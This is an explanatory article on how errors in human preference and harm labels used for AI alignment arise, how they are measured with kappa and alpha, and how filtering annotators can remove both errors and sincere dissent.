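# Quality control of human labels for AI alignment: tiers of trusted annotators and fast detection of errors

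## Where alignment labels come from and how they go wrong

Developers train and test AI systems partly on human judgements. For example, a person picks the better of two chatbot answers, rates how harmful a message is, or checks a line of algebra that a model wrote. Such a judgement is an alignment label when developers use it to shape or measure how a system behaves. People paid to produce these labels are annotators (companies also call them labelers, raters or contractors). Some of their labels are wrong, and quality control here means finding those labels, tracing the errors to a person, an instruction or a piece of software, and keeping the wrong labels out of training.

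The best-known use of these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first use annotators' choices to train a reward model, which can score any response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Nathan Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that developers use this indirect method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A labelling error therefore passes through two rounds of training before anyone sees its effect on the chatbot's behaviour.

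### Three kinds of label

A preference label records which of two responses an annotator judged better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 such comparisons, collected at the chip company NVIDIA. Its annotator guidelines include an example in which a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city, while Response 2 gives the right date and city but wrongly names England. Under the guidelines, annotators should prefer Response 1, even though it has more mistakes, because the user asked about the winner.

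A harm rating places a text in a category, such as "offensive" or "not offensive", or on a scale, such as one that runs up to 100. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One hypothetical annotator marks it offensive on two separate occasions, and another marks it harmless both times. Because each annotator is consistent, their disagreement may be a difference of opinion rather than an error.

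The third kind of label is a verdict on a single reasoning step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected about 800,000 of these on model-written solutions to math problems. Annotators marked each line positive, negative or neutral. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The model's solution calls the numerator x, writes the denominator as 3x − 7, and works line by line to 5x = 6x − 14. These lines are all correct. If the model had written 5x = 6x − 7 instead, the annotator would have marked that line negative and, in the main phase of the project, stopped there.

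### From the instructions to the reward model

NVIDIA's datasets are among the few where an outsider can trace most of how a preference label was made. Wang and colleagues took prompts that real users had typed into chatbots and had two different models from a pool of 17 answer each one. Their guidelines covered which tasks to skip (those containing personal data or asking for medical advice), how to rate each response on five qualities, and how to turn the ratings into a preference. Annotators were to consider helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and to slightly prefer the shorter response if they thought the two were tied. They could use a search engine but not AI tools.

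The guidelines then went to two vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators. Scale AI handled the general, science and coding tasks, and Translated handled languages other than English. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for scientific tasks and work experience in software for coding tasks. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better), with no zero. They each wrote a sentence or two to justify their score.

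Some projects have reviewers check the annotations. For the first dataset in the series, *HelpSteer* (2023), Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews on top of automated checks. The 2025 paper describes in more detail how the researchers filtered and combined the scores. They dropped a pair if any annotator had marked both responses invalid. Otherwise, they kept the three scores that were closest together and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than 2. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three scores. Suppose five annotators give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The first three scores average 1.67, so the pair enters the dataset as a 2, meaning Response 2 is better. Users can't tell from this score that two of the five annotators preferred the other response. Pairs whose average rounds to zero stay in the published data, but the researchers left them out when they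 trained their reward model.

Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones, and teams hope to see the labels improving their model by the fourth or fifth week. If they discover a misunderstanding only then, it has already affected most of the order.

The reward model's task is to predict the annotators' choices. The usual formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

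P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B). A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

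A wrong label on an easy pair moves the reward model more than a correct one does. If the model already scores A two points above B, a label for A agrees with the prediction and changes little, while a label for B produces a correction about seven times as strong (a ratio of 88 to 12). Recording how strongly annotators prefer a response does not necessarily reduce this effect, because training may not use that information. Lambert notes that in early work at Anthropic, annotators used an eight-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to a plain choice of A or B for training.

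### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

A wrong label matters more when it comes from a systematic error, because systematic errors lean the same way, while random errors are as likely to fall one way as the other. In an invented example, two groups of annotators compare a pair of responses in which the shorter one is better. People in the first group are a little careless, and each picks the worse response 20% of the time, whatever its length and independently of the others. People in the second group are attentive but like long answers, and each picks the longer response 60% of the time on this pair. The table gives the chance that a majority vote is wrong.

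| Annotators per pair | Careless group | Group that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

Buying more labels nearly cures the first group's errors and makes the second group's worse.

The same thing happens inside the reward model when each pair has only one label and there are many pairs. Suppose that 80 out of 100 careful annotators would choose A, and that one label in ten flips by accident. Then 74 labels favour A. A still ranks first, but the gap that the formula infers from the labels shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, so random errors cancel only in part. Now suppose that the shorter answer deserves a lead of 1 point, but annotators' taste for length adds 1.4 points to the longer one. They will choose as if the shorter answer were 0.4 points behind, which gives the 60% in the table. With more labels, the reward model estimates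 that 0.4 more exactly, but it cannot detect that the figure includes a taste for length.

Real labelling errors have mixed causes. Chew and colleagues treat an annotator's error as the sum of three parts: the difficulty of the item, the person's stable tendency to make errors, and the person's passing state. They tested this on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, then re-examined the answers two months later. All three parts varied measurably. Item difficulty varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 for stable tendency and 0.22 for passing state. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but this figure calls for some caution because the researchers identified those items from the annotators' own behaviour. The estimate of how much annotators differ is also limited because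 it is based on only four people.

### Five causes

The simplest cause of a wrong label is a slip, where the annotator knows the answer but clicks the wrong one, perhaps from tiredness or distraction, and would answer correctly on another day. Slips are the closest thing to purely random error, but they may not be entirely random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions affect annotators in ways that push many labels in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, offer some evidence that inconsistency skews ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency had been purely random, removing those annotators would have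 left the averages mostly unchanged.

An annotator who misreads a guideline will repeat the same error. For example, one who counts mistakes instead of weighing them will get the Euro 2024 pair wrong, along with every pair like it. If the guideline itself is unclear, many annotators may misread it in the same way. "Let's Verify Step by Step" (Lightman et al.) defines the neutral label in two ways. In the body of the paper, the label covers ambiguous steps, including subtly misleading ones. In the appendix on instructions, it covers steps that are correct and reasonable but make no progress. Two careful annotators could disagree because they followed different definitions.

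Low effort is harder to classify, because the damage depends on the shortcut. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, course slides on what labelling can borrow from survey research, list "satisficing" among the habits of survey respondents that may carry over to annotators: people give an answer that is good enough to let them move on. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response adds only random error, provided that the software shuffles the positions. Someone who glances at both and takes the one that looks more thorough adds systematic error. (An annotator who hands the work to a chatbot also belongs here.)

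Conscientious annotators also share biases. Lambert lists preferences for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings, and responses that flatter or agree with the user. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct during training. Flattery is a worse problem because buyers often wouldn't think to address it in the instructions. NVIDIA's rule that ties go to the shorter response counters the preference for length, though it replaces that bias with a smaller one toward short responses.

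Researchers cannot always tell whether a pattern in the labels comes from a habit the annotators share or from a real difference in the material. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, clustering near −2 and 2, while the averaged scores from Translated's annotators clustered near zero. The researchers mention two possible explanations but cannot separate them. The vendors may have trained their annotators differently, and Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the two responses were closer in quality.

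The last cause is software. An interface that shows two responses in shuffled order could have a bug that saves "A" when the annotator clicks B, and "B" when they click A. This would invert every label but leave agreement between annotators unchanged. A common check would miss it too. Wang and colleagues average all the scores to look for a bias towards the left or right position, and get −0.003. Inverting every label would change that to 0.003, which is just as close to zero. Catching the bug takes someone who knows the right answer. Interfaces can also shift labels without being broken. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task, in which the share of labels for offensive language ranged from 52% to 59% and the share for hate speech from 27% to 34%.

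### What laboratories and dataset papers disclose

Outsiders mostly cannot tell how common each of these causes is at the large AI companies. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them; the largest recent human datasets are in the HelpSteer series. The balance between human and AI-written preferences for the latest models is unknown. Companies disclose little partly because vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to publish the data they bought.

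Older disclosures show how much practice can differ. OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and selected its annotators partly by agreement. For "helpful" and "harmless", Anthropic's researchers chose to "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", as they wrote in a 2022 paper that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes. They banned a few very poor annotators but did not otherwise filter by measures of label quality, hoping that a larger, more varied set would work as well as a smaller, more closely checked one. Given the arithmetic above, this approach is likely to reduce random error but unlikely to correct biases that annotators share.

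*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets. People labelled, wrote or validated the data in 314 of them, and in 298 of those they did more than validate it. The table gives the share of papers with manual annotation that reported each check.

| Check | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Measured agreement between annotators | 52% |
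| Had someone validate finished annotations | 41% |
| Ran a pilot study | 22% |
| Trained the annotators | 18% |
| Estimated the rate of errors in the data | 18% |
| Removed poor annotators | 13% |
| Mixed in questions with known answers | 9% |

Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers, meaning those papers reported no check except, in some cases, combining several people's labels. They counted only what the papers mention, so some unreported checks may have happened. But their sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, and they regard their own figures as optimistic. A single expert did all the grading, going over the same papers repeatedly. The sample dates from November 2022, before any of the HelpSteer releases.

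Even the papers that estimated an error rate often had weak evidence for it. The median sample was 200 items. If 12 of those are wrong, the estimate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. For TACRED, a dataset about relations between named people and organisations, the creators inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of around 6.7%. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and found 23.9%.

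## When a disagreement is an error

An error rate like the one for TACRED makes sense only if each item has a right answer. TACRED's items generally do, because a sentence either states that someone works for an organisation or it doesn't. Alignment labels are often less clear. If four annotators prefer response A and a fifth prefers B, the fifth may have made a mistake or may want something different from a chatbot, and the dataset looks the same in both cases.

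### Four reasons for an odd label

In the Euro 2024 pair, an annotator who prefers Response 2 because they believe England won has made a factual error. An annotator who knows Spain won but counts mistakes instead of weighing them has broken the guidelines.

A sincere difference of values is harder to resolve. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response says physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists methods. Two annotators can know the same facts about animals, follow the same instructions, and still prefer different responses.

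Some annotators have no opinion but must still give a rating. In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One annotator rated this exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes and have known about them since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

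| Reason for the label | What could settle it | If the person answers again | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake about a fact | An outside source | Usually the same answer | Correct the label |
| Breach of the guidelines | The guidelines or their authors | The same if they misread, different if they slipped | Correct the label, and the guideline if it is unclear |
| Difference of values | Nothing outside the annotator | Usually the same answer | Keep both views |
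| No opinion | Nothing | The answer drifts | Discard it, or offer "no preference" |

Asking people twice helps find those with no opinion, but it can't distinguish a firm view from a mistake they repeat. Some cases also fall between the last two rows. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference: the annotator may have seen the reply as balanced on one day and evasive on another, and both readings are reasonable.

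*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sorts disagreement into only two categories, noise from human error or poor methods and signal from people's beliefs and experience. This is enough to decide whether to keep a label, but not whether to correct an annotator or rewrite an instruction. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) notes that causes can interact. People from different groups may read an ambiguous sentence in systematically different ways, in which case both the wording and the annotators' backgrounds contribute to the disagreement.

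### How often one side is simply wrong

Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets with several annotators per pair: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with about 12,000. After setting aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes. The columns add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes.

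| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

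The researchers conclude that taste or unclear requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting label as a mistake, but the exact shares are less certain than they appear. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately when classifying the same pairs. A difference in length between two responses doesn't prove that anyone chose by length. A researcher who misses a factual error will attribute the disagreement to something else, so the figures for errors may be too low.

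Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that disagreement also depends on how researchers ask the question. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses twice, once by choosing between the two and once by rating each response separately. Two students judged each pair. The sets of pairs that caused strong disagreement in the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. Some of that mismatch is probably chance, since two people are too few to show reliably whether a pair is divisive. Still, it is a reason to try another format before blaming either the pair or the person.

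### Three hard cases

Most annotators can be wrong when an answer is fluent but false. One HelpSteer2 user asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a certain group in number theory, meaning a number whose powers produce every member of the group. One response confidently offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for listing prime numbers. Suppose four annotators don't know this and prefer that response, while a mathematician prefers the other one. The four are wrong about a fact, but a check for unusual labels would flag the mathematician. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators' ratings of correctness agree almost perfectly with their ratings of overall quality, so an error they miss is likely to affect which response they prefer.

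Another annotator might spot the error and prefer the response anyway because the rest of it is useful. They have made no factual mistake, but they may have breached the guidelines, depending on how annotators are told to weigh usefulness against accuracy. Written justifications like those NVIDIA collects would help a reviewer tell these cases apart.

A borderline medical refusal can involve all four reasons at once. Suppose a user has taken one painkiller and asks how much of another they can safely add. Response A gives a figure with a warning, and Response B declines and suggests calling a pharmacist. An annotator might choose B because they think the figure is wrong, because they believe company policy forbids dosage advice, or because they think chatbots shouldn't give such advice even when it is accurate. They might also choose B without ever having thought about the question. Another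 annotator might choose A because the user may not be able to reach a pharmacist that night.

It is too early to call either choice an error. A pharmacist can first check whether the figure is right, and the people who wrote the policy can then check whether it allows the answer. If both are so, the remaining disagreement is about values. NVIDIA's rule of skipping requests for medical advice avoids bad labels, but it also means a reward model can't learn from the dataset which medical advice is acceptable.

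When two replies are equally good, neither choice is wrong, and forcing a choice produces a label that reflects no preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students could answer "no preference" and did so 20% of the time. Their choices matched the preferences implied by their own separate ratings only 60% of the time, but this rises to 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice. Most of the apparent inconsistency therefore involved ties, and only about 12% of comparisons were outright reversals. If 20% of pairs are true ties and annotators must choose, a perfectly careful annotator who picks at random on those pairs will contradict themselves on 10% of all repeated questions.

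When two responses are truly tied, annotators' random choices do little harm if the reward model is trained on every label. The choices split about evenly, and the Bradley–Terry formula then correctly gives the two responses equal scores. A majority vote turns the same labels into a win for one response. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref both ways. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, where the ideal is 50%, the model trained on majority votes gave the higher-scored response a 66% chance of being preferred, on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on all the labels. The drawback of training on all the labels was lower confidence on pairs where annotators agreed, at 67% instead of 79%.

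Majority voting also hides sincere disagreement. On HelpSteer2, a model trained to predict combined scores out of 5 scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and still 1.34 points apart when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

### Extension, evidence and authority

How to handle a dissenting label depends on what annotators are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Under the extension model, annotators should answer as the system's designers would. Under the evidence model, they help the designers learn a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, their choices count because of who they are, much as a citizen's vote does.

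| Model | A bad label is one that... | Remove people who... | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | the designers would overrule | often depart from the designers' judgments | Tone of voice |
| Evidence about facts | is false | lack the expertise to judge | Medication dosage |
| Evidence about a community's views | misreports what the annotator or community thinks | answer insincerely or don't know the community | Offensive words in popular music |
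| Authority | comes from someone with no standing to decide | don't belong in a representative sample | Whether to answer a disputed political question |

Coyne directly discusses grounds for removal for the first two rows. The rules in the last two rows follow from his account of who should be in the pool. For those last two, he advises against validating labels by agreement between annotators or against answers written by the designers, because a faithful picture of a divided public will contain disagreement.

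OpenAI's work on InstructGPT fits the extension model almost completely. The researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they chose annotators using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own judgments. Under the extension model, an annotator's disagreement with the researchers counts as an error even if it is sincere. Coyne places Anthropic's more hands-off 2022 project under the evidence model.

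Teams can easily mix the models by accident. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting how a dataset was labelled, gives the example of a team that wanted to hear from people with direct experience of online harassment. The team also screened out anyone who failed to label as toxic several tweets that it considered unambiguously toxic. It was therefore treating these people as better judges than itself while removing those who disagreed with it. Coyne calls this kind of conflict self-defeat. The screening may still be sensible if the tweets are clear-cut, but it enforces the team's definition of toxicity.

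The authority model is the hardest of the three to satisfy. A lone contractor has no special right to decide how a chatbot behaves. Coyne thinks a group could acquire that right if it were random or representative and the company had agreed to be bound by its choices. He acknowledges that few datasets have representative annotators. He recommends splitting a task into parts and choosing one of the three models for each. In the painkiller case, a pharmacist would judge the dosage, trained staff would judge company policy, and perhaps a representative panel would judge the remaining question. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each part counts when they conflict.

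### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues instead ask whether an annotator holds a preference at all, and they compare each person with themselves. Their first dataset, PRISM, contains people's ratings of chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. The second, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains 150 prompts chosen partly to provoke disagreement. One hundred annotators rated the harmfulness of these prompts from 0 to 100.

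The researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. They found such gaps in 240 of 673 PluriHarms comparisons (36%). The rate for PRISM is unclear because the main text reports 136 of 683 comparisons (20%), while an appendix reports 55% for a much larger pool with the same similarity threshold.

Two closer tests give the best evidence of bad labels. In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 signs of confusion or inattention, and 1 a real but unsettled view. In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. An annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding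 a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

These tests did not decide which annotators to filter out, however. For that, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm and calculated a ratio for each person and group:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the group / average variance of random sets of their ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings for privacy, for example, are as scattered as a random selection of their ratings. Ratings with a lower ratio count as more consistent.

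Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than those above the median. The paper's abstract describes this gap as a 13-point shift caused by filtering, but if the two groups are equal in size, dropping the more inconsistent one raises the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The headline figure of 18.6% for flipped majority labels is harder to trace. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole pool, the majority label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Adding the two counts gives 18.7%, which is close to the headline figure, but the second count comes from keeping the inconsistent annotators, so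 it doesn't measure the effect of filtering them out.

Even the lower figure would matter for a safety dataset, but it shows only that the removed labels were different. The ratio can count against annotators who make careful distinctions. In an invented example, five prompts about privacy run from mild to severe. A strict annotator scores them all 90, while a more permissive one scores the three mildest 10 and the two worst 90. Both would give the same scores if asked again. If each also uses both 10 and 90, and no other scores, on the remaining prompts, the strict annotator has a ratio of 0 and the permissive one has a ratio above 1, which is supposed to mean worse than random. This could produce at least part of the link between inconsistency and permissiveness, even if no annotator was careless.

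To show that the removed labels were worse, researchers would need to find that the people who gave them also contradict themselves on identical questions, or that a reward model trained without those labels does better on an independent test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open how removing the labels affects reward models.

### Does filtering silence minorities?

Critics of filtering worry that it removes people with minority views and then presents the remaining labels as a consensus. This is a serious problem when "inconsistent" means disagreeing with other annotators, because the filter can then exclude someone who gives the same answer every time. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews datasets in which people judge arguments, and identifies three whose creators excluded annotators for being inconsistent with their fellow annotators.

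Researchers can test whether a person is inconsistent without comparing their answers with the majority's. They can repeat a question later, reword it, or check whether the person's answers contradict each other. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes a test for contradictions in which annotators estimated the chance that they would prefer image X to image Y and, separately, the chance that they would prefer Y to X. The researchers excluded people whose two estimates added up to more than 110%. Someone with very unusual taste in images can easily pass this test, but it may favour people who are comfortable with probabilities. Only 29 of the 60 recruits remained after this check and others on language and instructions.

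Somewhat reassuringly, Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences in their inconsistency ratio. But their filter still disproportionately removed people with permissive views of harm. The reply therefore works better for repeated questions than for the ratio they used. However, repeated questions miss people who consistently read an instruction differently, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive".

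*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested which annotators common filters remove. The test required data that still included known spammers, meaning people whom earlier quality checks had marked as unreliable, and only two of 22 datasets were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. The other was an opinion survey of 207 workers, including 40 spammers, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers ranked people by each of three scores and removed the lowest first. The scores were average kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance; CrowdTruth, which measures agreement but makes allowance for ambiguous items; and MACE, a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer.

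On the worker survey, kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth were never more accurate at separating spammers from genuine annotators than keeping everyone. On the harm ratings, kappa and MACE beat keeping everyone only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and CrowdTruth soon did worse. Across the two datasets, Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing under 5%, because larger cuts push the average labels away from those of the genuine annotators. But 5% of 123 people is about 6, so even a perfect filter at that setting would leave 13 of the 19 spammers.

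The filters fail because they target people who answer erratically. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks "No" will agree with colleagues fairly often if "No" is the most common answer, while a thoughtful dissenter may not. The results show that filters remove sincere dissenters, but not which demographic groups those people belong to. They also come from only two datasets, and the earlier checks may have mislabelled some people as spammers.

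*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated the problem with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a known minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. The two groups held opposite views on some items. Standard methods, including MACE, recovered the majority's views well but got the minority's wrong more often as the share of these divisive items grew. A simple vote shows why. If five people are picked at random from this pool for each item, minority members outnumber the others only about 6% of the time, and about a third of items get no minority label.

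Their alternative, NUTMEG, estimates a separate true label for each group, so disagreeing with the other group doesn't lower an annotator's estimated reliability. Its estimates of individual reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The researchers warn that the standard approach can make good annotators look poor. NUTMEG requires each person's group as input. It also assumes that sincere members of a group all agree, so someone who sincerely disagrees with their own group still looks unreliable.

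## Agreement between annotators and what it says about each of them

Kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all start from how often people give the same label to the same item. Agreement is easy to measure because it needs no answer key, only two or more labels per item. Using it to judge one person is harder, because a disagreement between two people doesn't show which of them was wrong.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

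Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. With more than two annotators, researchers can average it over every pair. Raw agreement can be badly misleading when one label is much more common than the others.

For *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 people at Google Health from teams that collected labels from medical experts. They describe a worker who labelled images much faster than everyone else and marked nearly all of them as healthy. Because most of the images were healthy, this worker's accuracy on images with known answers was not dramatically lower than other people's, but the worker found almost none of the disease.

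Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is raw agreement. P_e is the agreement to expect if each person kept their own mix of labels but scattered them at random over the items. For a yes-or-no question:

P_e = (yes₁ × yes₂) + (no₁ × no₂)

where yes₁ is the share of items that the first person marks "yes", and so on. Suppose 2.4% of items are positive and one annotator always answers "no". That annotator agrees with a perfect colleague 97.6% of the time, but P_e is also 97.6%, so kappa is 0.

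The figure of 2.4% comes from a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Contractors read short passages of fan fiction and decided whether the last sentence introduced a new injury. Two people labelled each test item, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. One test set contained ordinary passages, and the other contained passages that contractors had rewritten to fool an automatic injury detector. The paper gives no kappa, but we can estimate it from the paper's counts if we assume that each item is either injurious or not, and that both annotators marked injuries at the rate found in the final labels.

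| | Ordinary passages | Rewritten passages |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.391% | 10.2% |
| Share with an injury | 2.4% | 84% (assumed) |
| Agreement expected by chance | 95.3% | 73.1% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The two annotators disagreed on only 0.391% of ordinary passages, but kappa indicates slightly weaker agreement because injuries are so rare. Together, the annotators would have made about 4,800 "injury" marks on the 100,033 passages, and 391 of those marks, or 8%, had no match from the other annotator.

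The kappa of 0.62 is much less certain, because the disagreement rate and the 84% used to calculate it may come from different sets of items. Ziegler and colleagues report 351 disagreements, a rate of 10.2%, which implies about 3,440 items. But the table that gives the 84% lists only 1,584 rewritten passages. If all 351 disagreements were among those passages, the rate would be 22% and kappa only about 0.18. If there were 3,440 items and half contained an injury, kappa would be 0.80.

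Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on the annotators' accuracy. Two annotators who are each right 95% of the time, whatever the true label, and who make their errors independently will agree on 90.5% of items. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the items are positive but only 0.29 if 2.4% are, even though their accuracy is the same. A low kappa on rare harms is therefore weak evidence against the annotators, and comparing kappas across datasets can easily mislead.

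Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators, including those who skipped some items. It measures disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two labels drawn from anywhere in the dataset. For categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For scores, researchers can use the squared difference, so the distance between 2 and 3 is 1 and the distance between −3 and 3 is 36. As with kappa, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

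For categories, the exact formulas are:

D_o = (1/n) × sum over items of [mismatched pairs on the item / (m − 1)]

D_e = mismatched pairs in the whole dataset / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the total number of labels, m is the number of labels on an item, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. Items with a single label drop out. Suppose annotators give four pairs of responses the labels AAA, BBB, AAB and BB. That makes 11 labels, 5 of them A and 6 of them B. Only AAB contains mismatches, and it has 4, so D_o is (1/11) × (4/2) = 0.18. The dataset as a whole has 2 × 5 × 6 = 60 mismatches, so D_e is 60/110 = 0.55. Alpha is 0.67, so one odd label out of 11 is enough to bring it down by a third.

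Alpha is a single number for a whole group, so it is better for testing instructions than for testing individual annotators. A dermatology manager told Freeman and colleagues about a team that set a target alpha before starting large-scale work. If a small pilot missed the target, the team looked at the cases with the most disagreement, asked the workers how they had read the question, rewrote the guidelines and ran another pilot of the same size. A pathology team learned to do this after finding that half of its workers had read a question one way and half another, which made at least half of its data useless.

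However, reaching the target doesn't prove that the labels are right. If the new guidelines contain a mistake, annotators who follow them will agree on wrong labels.

### Agreement in published preference data

Annotators often agree much less about preferences than they did about injuries in Redwood's project. Anthropic's 2022 paper on helpful and harmless assistants reported that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on average. The researchers did little filtering, so removing poor annotators or hard items did little to raise this figure. With two options, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is only 0.26.

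The crowdworkers' accuracy is hard to infer from the 63% agreement rate. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers always found it, the crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally reliable and made independent errors, each was right about 76% of the time. Neither calculation applies if many of the pairs were matters of taste.

Agreement looks much better in a more recent paper, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reward-model test built from 3,725 comparisons of text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three annotators labelled each comparison, and alpha was 0.701. If the three possible labels (A, B or a tie) were equally common, any two annotators would have agreed about 80% of the time.

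Some of the gap with Anthropic's data comes from the task. Each comparison in Omni-Reward had a written criterion. In one example, a user asks how to find the password to a neighbour's wifi, and the annotator has to choose the response that more strongly discourages unethical behaviour. This is a much narrower question than which response is better. The annotators were three PhD students who co-wrote the paper and had written the criteria themselves, so they probably understood the task in the same way far more often than strangers would.

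Jin and colleagues also removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators could not reach a consensus. They report the alpha right after describing the second removal, but don't say whether it includes the removed samples.

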